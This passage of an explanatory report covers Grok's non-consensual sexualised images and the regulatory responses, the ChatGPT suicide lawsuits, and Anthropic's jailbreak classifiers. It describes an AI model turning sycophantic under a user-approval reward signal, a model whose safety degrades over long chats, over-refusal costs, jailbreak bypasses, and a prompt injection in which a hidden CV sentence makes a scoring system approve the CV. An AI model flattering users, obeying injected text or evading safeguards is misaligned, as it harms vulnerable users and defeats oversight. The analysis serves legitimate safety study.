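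xAI and X Corp. told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, and that users bore "primary responsibility" for what they generated. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

xAI's own privacy assessment had the same gap. It recognised that someone could use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it relied partly on limiting how much people could do without logging in, so that xAI could identify offenders and ban them. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The company did not assess @Grok separately, on the grounds that the account merely gave people another way to reach existing functions. That overlooked the automatic publication, which makes a great deal of difference to the person in the picture.

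Victims could only complain after an image was posted. Of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample, 29 were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct web address. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts in response to user reports in Canada. Nobody knows how many Canadians appeared in the images, but 126 looks very low for a country with 8.8 million daily X users. People can only report an image once they know it exists.

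To protect the people pictured effectively, a safeguard has to apply before the image exists. xAI could have blocked Grok from undressing anyone, or let the person who posted a photo decide whether others could edit it. The second option would not protect people whose photos someone else had posted.

### What each restriction changed

X first searched for offending posts and removed them. On 8 January it limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the number of images, but subscribers could continue. AI Forensics found that subscribers had made 22 percent of the account's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Anyone could still generate images through the app and website.

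On 14 January X announced that it had blocked @Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block also covered paying users. The companies later told the Canadian commissioner that they had introduced the block for @Grok on 8 January and extended it to the chat window, app and website on 14 January.

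The evidence fits their account of @Grok fairly well. AI Forensics sampled images again on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10 percent showed people in minimal attire, compared with about half two weeks earlier. But Conger and colleagues found that @Grok, though it now largely ignored requests for bikinis, would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Their account of the other versions is much harder to accept. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let people make sexual content in private. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress photos of himself for free in the app, in the chat window and on the website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Reuters reporters then found that the chatbot kept producing sexualised images even after they warned it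 that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. xAI responded to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies".

X also sanctioned accounts while it made the technical changes. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police. The threat may have deterred people, but a suspension comes after the image is public, and a rule aimed at repeat offenders lets many first offences through. X would also have had an enormous number of accounts to review, since about 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, although many of those requests broke no rule.

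In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations of its rules on unwanted sexual content, but did not make clear how many violations there had been before. xAI later described further changes, including better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and an end to free image generation in the Imagine section of its app and website. In findings dated 11 June 2026, the commissioner acknowledged these safeguards but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

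That month, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported explicit images and videos on Grok's own website, although X had said in April that it strictly prohibited such material. The files became unavailable after WIRED asked about them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* notes that they came from public creations made with Grok Imagine. WIRED did not measure a rate, so its findings don't show how much the problem had shrunk since January. But the company's monitoring should have found the files before reporters did, since they were on public pages.

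### Who had warned of it

Fifteen consumer and child-safety groups had predicted much of this four months before it happened. On 14 August 2025 they wrote to American law enforcers and the Federal Trade Commission about a new "spicy" mode that could turn generated pictures into nude videos (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). A journalist at The Verge had just obtained such videos of the singer Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Grok did not then offer the mode for uploaded photos. The groups warned that the company could lift this limit at any time, and that a "torrent" of non-consensual deepfakes would follow.

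They wrote again on 5 January 2026. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) said that the product in the first complaint had at least put some obstacles in the way of using real photos. The August letter was about videos, and its signatories did not foresee strangers tagging Grok's public account in replies to people's posts. But they did identify the product, the safeguard that mattered and the likely result in advance, whereas most of Tay's critics wrote after the event.

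The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) finds that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

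### "Bad actors" or "a feature"

Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits against Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The complaint cites the marketing of spicy mode and published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent". Virginia also alleges that limiting Grok's account to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable, and that X misled the public in January about its restrictions. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

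xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok, and that the people who try to make sexual images of children should be prosecuted. It had earlier told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" got around its filters with innocent-looking words.

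The allegations are unproven, as the Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) stresses. Both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add less independent evidence than readers might expect from their length.

The company is right that a person chose to make every request, and some people surely did evade the filters. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, so evasion can't account for most of the images. The claim to have acted "promptly" is also hard to defend. The companies say they began investigating on 28 December, and they introduced their first technical restrictions on 8 January. All 4.4 million images that Conger and colleagues counted date from that period, including 8 January itself, and Musk was publicising the feature at the start of it.

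The rapid fall in sexualised images after the restrictions is the best evidence that design mattered. The subscription rule also changed who was using the account, and some users probably moved to the app, so design may not explain the whole fall. Still, xAI cut the share of sexualised images from about half to under a tenth in two weeks, so it could very likely have launched with a share close to the lower figure. The Canadian commissioner similarly found that xAI could have built a safer editor at comparable cost if it had planned for misuse. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes the finding to mean that developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse.

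Whether xAI deliberately made the safeguards weak depends on what intent is alleged. The public record supports the claim that the company chose to be more permissive about sexual content than its competitors, and advertised this. It does not show that anyone at xAI wanted people to abuse women and children, and the company's terms of use forbade pornographic depictions of real people. Virginia can probably succeed without proving that anyone wanted such abuse, because it mainly claims that the companies misrepresented their safeguards.

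### Three unfinished investigations

The British regulator Ofcom opened its case under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. After X fixed a flaw in its age checks, Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from pornography, without making findings. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

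The European Commission is investigating X's handling of Grok under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle described that case as still pending on 3 December. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly over the site's blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US government.

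Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has finished investigating but considers the complaint well-founded and unresolved. The companies refused his recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient, but they agreed to annual independent audits and to quarterly reports with figures on the safeguards' effectiveness. Dufresne can't fine them or order them to comply, and his office has used the case to ask for both powers.

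### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The AI Act's new ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Irish MEP Michael McNamara led the work on the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the law. It forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes lifelike pictures, videos or recordings depicting the intimate parts of someone who can be recognised, or depicting them in a sexually explicit act, unless they have expressly consented. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Because the consent must come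 from the person depicted, the rule protects people who have never used the system.

The ban very probably also covers general-purpose products such as Grok, though this is less obvious, and permits them if their safeguards are good enough. Faisal describes its target as systems "designed" to create such images, which could be read to exclude Grok because xAI designed it to do many other things. But Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as abuse detection. That condition would be pointless if the ban covered only dedicated nudification apps, since no safeguard could make those acceptable.

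It is unclear how effective safeguards must be to count as "adequate". Someone will eventually get past the filters of almost any capable image model, so the word can hardly mean perfect, and regulators will probably ask for the evidence of effectiveness that Canada's commissioner did not get. It is also unclear how the ban applies to developers who publish a model for others to download. The ban covers systems, so these developers could argue that whoever turned the model into an app is responsible.

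The ban may not cover many of the images the researchers counted on X. Their totals include images of people in swimwear and underwear, which do not necessarily show intimate parts or explicit activity. AI Forensics had argued in January that laws limited to sexually explicit material miss much of the harm, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU as the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). A few days are too short to judge enforcement, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. Her criticism is strongest for @Grok, which published its images on a platform that the Act plainly covers. AI Forensics maintains that the Act did not extend to Grok's separate app and website,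 where people could make far more explicit images. The new ban gives regulators a power over that app and website that they seem to have lacked.

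## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide: harm that builds over many messages

Grok's image editor harmed people who had asked it for nothing, and a single request was enough. The lawsuits over OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, mostly concern harm to its own users, some of whom had confided in it for months. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and that August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and Samaritans runs a helpline in Britain.)

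### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI denies

The family's original *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers Jay Edelson and colleagues, gives a longer account. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and a sense that life had no meaning, and the lawyers allege that by January 2025 it was discussing suicide methods with him. They also allege that when he wrote about leaving a sign of his plans for his family to find, so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to the allegations in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit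 From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

The lawyers blame ChatGPT's design, saying that it stored intimate details, imitated empathy, agreed with whatever Adam wrote and kept inviting him to write more. They also point to two changes in OpenAI's instructions for its models. They say that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to help users "feel heard and understood" and never quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead.

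OpenAI gives an earlier date for the softer approach. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. This approach makes sense because "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to somebody in despair. The lawyers' better point is that the May 2024 instructions conflicted. A model told to keep talking and not to encourage self-harm cannot follow both instructions when the conversation itself is doing the damage.

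In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also complained that the family had quoted his chats selectively. It filed the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

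In its August post, published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its classifier had sometimes failed to block replies because it rated them as less serious than they were. OpenAI did not say whether either failure had occurred in Adam's case.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, which also makes chatbot incidents hard for researchers to code, and nobody can test whether a better chatbot would have changed Adam's last months. But both sides' figures indicate that the system repeatedly registered the danger, much as Tesla's system had logged George McGee's 23 strikeouts. OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times. Those referrals may well show that the model often replied as intended, but they also suggest that nothing further happened when they did not work.

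Adam's case has not yet gone to trial. Despite the Raines' opposition, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined it with eleven other lawsuits and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability, and the families argue that it is a product with design defects.

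State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states did in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents.

### Whether seeking comfort is misuse

As a fallback, OpenAI argues in its answer that, to the extent that anything caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted by Futurism from NBC News). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that the rules he had allegedly broken required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm. Defendants commonly plead every defence they might need, so OpenAI probably means to rely on this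 one less than the passage suggests. Edelson replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of these words to defend. OpenAI says it had been training models since early 2023 to respond to people who write that they want to hurt themselves, so it must have foreseen such conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, and as a share they are, but ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the same share would be about a million people every week.

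The rule against self-harm is also very unlikely to have protected anyone. It is addressed to people in a crisis, who are probably not reading the terms of service, and it forbids the situation that the safeguards exist to handle. It may have some use in court, where foreseeable misuse counted against Tesla in Florida.

OpenAI has a fair point about scale. In May 2025 it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". A company can know that some users will be in distress and still be surprised by how many there are, or by how long they stay. Ryan McBain, a RAND policy researcher who has studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that it is unclear whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship, and that conversations which start out harmless "can evolve in various directions" (Adam's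 began with geometry and chemistry).

### How a dangerous conversation can pass every check

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss this kind of drift completely. Suppose that a classifier scores each message for risk from 0 to 1 and triggers an offer of help at 0.7. A student sends one message a week for five weeks, with these invented scores:

| Week | Message | Score | Running total |
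|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleeps badly and dreads school | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Has stopped seeing friends | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Feels like a burden at home | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Can't picture next year | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Wants help finding the dog a new home | 0.1 | 1.7 |

No message reaches 0.7, so nothing happens, although anyone who read all five would be worried. A second rule, which adds up the scores from the past five weeks and triggers at 1.5, would flag the student in week 4, but it would also flag somebody who had sent fifteen harmless messages that scored 0.1 each.

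Adding up scores also misses the significance of the last message. Asking for help rehoming a dog is ordinary for most people, but from this student it could mean that they don't expect to be alive to look after it. A system has to read the new message together with the earlier ones to notice that.

The model that writes the replies can also fail over time. In an August 2025 post, OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" gives an answer that breaks its rules. The company says parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If most of its safety training used short exchanges, hundreds of intimate messages in one tone could outweigh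 that training.

There was also a gap when a user disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond properly in that situation, although ChatGPT already had a memory feature that carried personal details between chats. The product could therefore feel like a friend who remembered everything, without reliably carrying over a disclosure of suicidal intent that a friend would have acted on.

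### The update that flattered users

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its users, is particularly dangerous for people at risk of suicide. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, much more sycophantic, and withdrew the update within days. Adam had died two weeks earlier, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, and his parents' complaint concerns GPT-4o as OpenAI launched it in May 2024. But the episode is the best public evidence of how OpenAI was deciding what to release that spring, because *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it in detail.

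OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. This signal and other changes involving memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

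The update then passed its tests. Automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and some were researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release included questions about suicide, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they could miss harm to a lonely person who enjoys being agreed with and probably clicks thumbs-up.

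Some expert testers who talked to the model before release said it felt slightly off. They worried mainly about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

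The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, so they changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This quick recovery came from watching the model in use. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the model's behaviour.

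The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it in order to win a race for market share, and they note that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold people's attention. The April episode shows that a company can train a model to encourage dependence without intending to, if it treats users' approval as a measure of quality and nobody checks separately whether what users like is good for them. The episode doesn't prove the lawyers' accusation, because a company that sincerely wanted to please its users could have made the same mistake.

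OpenAI promised that behavioural problems could block a release, even when the evidence was testers' impressions, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. These measures address the organisational failure more directly than any filter would.

### Better replies, by OpenAI's own count

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on a new version of its default model, GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians had written ideal answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards had become 65 percent less frequent. In a set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The new model scored 91 percent on an automated test of more than 1,000 hard cases, up from 77 percent for the previous GPT-5.

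These are substantial gains, and the clinicians' comparison is the most convincing because it doesn't rely on OpenAI's software to grade itself. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. Many of these conversations have no settled right answer for a model to learn, so a score of 91 percent measures agreement with OpenAI's guidelines more than it measures good care.

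In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to address gradual harm (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can take into account in a later chat. Safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent in long single conversations and by 39 percent across several conversations. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but some mistaken notes could still carry over from one chat to the next.

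The size of these improvements is hard to judge because OpenAI's announcement gives no starting point. A rise from 40 to 60 percent is an improvement of 50 percent, and so is a rise from 60 to 90. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the October 2025 report, which said that the latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. A score of 95 percent can't rise by half, so the later tests must have been harder or different. Changing tests in this way is sensible, but it means outsiders can't track progress from one announcement to the next.

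All these figures come from the company that the families are suing, and they measure what the model wrote, not whether users called a helpline, told a friend or came to less harm. The model's replies have very probably improved, but nobody knows whether fewer people have died as a result. To find out, independent researchers would need access to far more than sample conversations.

One lawsuit concerns a death that came after many of the changes. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The claims are untested, and one case is weak evidence about rates. The death also came three weeks before OpenAI announced the safety summaries. But if the account is accurate, the 2025 improvements did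 not prevent the kind of failure they were meant to address.

### Parents, ages and human reviewers

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent, give parents controls and end conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI also said it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying.

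Parental controls help only if a parent sets them up, and the parents with the most reason to do so may not know it. "We were not worried," Mathias's father said of his son's use of ChatGPT. Alerting a parent can also do harm, because a teenager may be in distress over something at home, or may stop confiding in anyone after learning that a parent will be told.

Stronger default protections for minors would not depend on parents, but OpenAI can apply them only to users whom it knows or believes to be under 18. The states that sued in October accuse it of failing to take proper steps to find out users' ages. Lawyers for Florida's attorney general allege that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in that state. If OpenAI asks for a birth date, users can easily enter a false one. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but it would make hundreds of millions of adults hand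 over sensitive records before they could talk privately. Age prediction software estimates a user's age from how they write and use their account. It asks less of users, but it requires the company to profile everyone and will misjudge some people. Mistaking a teenager for an adult removes protection from someone who needs it, while the opposite mistake is mostly an annoyance, so it makes sense to apply the stricter settings when a user's age is in doubt. None of these measures would protect vulnerable adults, who brought or inspired many of the other lawsuits.

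OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that launched in May 2026. A user nominates another adult, who has to accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with a suggestion to check in but no transcript.

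Human review is needed because, as with guns in schools, most alarms about something so rare will be false. Suppose OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent is right, and a detector catches 90 percent of those users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so about one flag in eight would be right. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale the detector would produce some ten million flags a week, and reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 20,000 full-time staff. A small team could review them all only if the software flagged far fewer cases, and the software would then miss some people who need help.

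Reviewers also have to read some of the most private things people write. OpenAI limits the intrusion by making the feature optional, withholding transcripts from the contact and keeping safety summaries only for a limited time. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but might refer threats against others. The armed response to a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School is another reason for caution about calling the police, since a mistaken police visit does much more damage than a mistaken message to a friend. However, users have to enrol before a crisis and nominate a contact, and the most isolated may have no one to nominate.

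## Filters, exploit prevention and monitoring against malicious users of AI models

Adam Raine wrote openly to ChatGPT about suicide, but spies and criminals usually hide their purpose from the AI models they use. Developers try to stop them mainly with technology, and this is perhaps the problem technology is most likely to solve. xAI had a commercial reason to be permissive about sexual images, whereas no developer seeks ransomware gangs as customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on its defences and long accounts of the abuse it has caught. Most of the evidence about Claude therefore comes from Anthropic itself, which has an interest in looking careful, although it also reports failures it could have kept quiet.

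### Classifiers trained from written rules

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, are the most dangerous kind because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system for blocking universal jailbreaks.

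The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is permitted. For example, the rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample requests and replies, some permitted and some forbidden. Software then translates and rewords the samples and combines them with known jailbreaks, and the researchers train classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new samples.

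Anthropic trained two classifiers, one to read the user's request and one to score Claude's reply as Claude wrote it. If the score passed a threshold, the second classifier stopped the reply. A similar check on everything Tay posted could have caught the text that users told it to repeat.

To test a prototype classifier system, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them got all ten answered even half as fully as an unguarded model would have. The prototype refused far too many ordinary requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, nearly all of which must have been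 harmless, and required 23.7 percent more computation. During a bug-bounty programme, however, testers found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Those figures are out of date. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks got through because the request and the reply each looked harmless when classified separately. They replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates both together. This increased the filter's compute use by half, so they added a check that runs first and uses less compute.

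In the final design, the first check is a linear probe. While a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of internal numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score. On one mid-sized model this would take about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A high score sends the exchange to the stronger classifier, and the system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, traces this kind of arrangement back to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to discard most of the candidates.

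Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
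| One classifier that reads both | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last design is the cheapest, adding about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic measured its refusal rate by running it in the background on real traffic for a month, during which the probe sent about 5.5 percent of that traffic to the second stage.

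It is harder to tell whether Cunningham and colleagues are right that the last design is also the most secure. Testers found one flaw in it in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's failure rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 flaws in nearly a million attempts, which is better evidence of progress. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version before it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

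A filter can reduce harm even if experts can beat it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, propose that developers estimate how much effort it takes to evade a safeguard and use that estimate to calculate the remaining risk. A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to beat is useful against people who would give up after two, but much less useful once the expert publishes the method.

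### Fable 5 and the price of caution

Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited ones such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it aimed to block the two most dangerous categories. As a safety margin, it also aimed to block many requests in the third category, which it considered low-risk. A weaker model answered the blocked requests.

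Anthropic said that at launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5 percent of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent for the January filter, because it is only an upper limit and a session can contain many requests.

The launch version of the classifier blocked almost all questions about biology. In August, Anthropic retrained it on rules that described harmless uses in more detail, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could then ask about their lab results or biology homework, but professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, still advises against using these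 models for biology research or drug development. Anthropic may also charge for biology requests that it blocks before Claude replies, including harmless ones blocked by mistake.

Anthropic initially hid one set of filters, which restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. After users objected, the company made these filters visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it had hidden them because people find it harder to work around filters they can't see, so the developer can aim them more narrowly and block fewer harmless requests. However, people can't appeal against a filter they don't know about.

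Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available to selected defenders. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and most users did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

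Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities that were found using the reported bypass. A new classifier blocks the bypass more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability, and the fix inconveniences ordinary programmers.

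Part of the trouble was that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021. It would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends on what else is available to attackers, not only on the model's behaviour.

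### Prompt injection and the case for fewer permissions

Classifiers like these mainly guard against the person using the model. But AI systems also read web pages, emails and documents written by other people, some of whom are hostile. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that the system reads, and the system follows them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. He explains that a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Nothing inside the model reliably separates instructions from the text it is meant to process.

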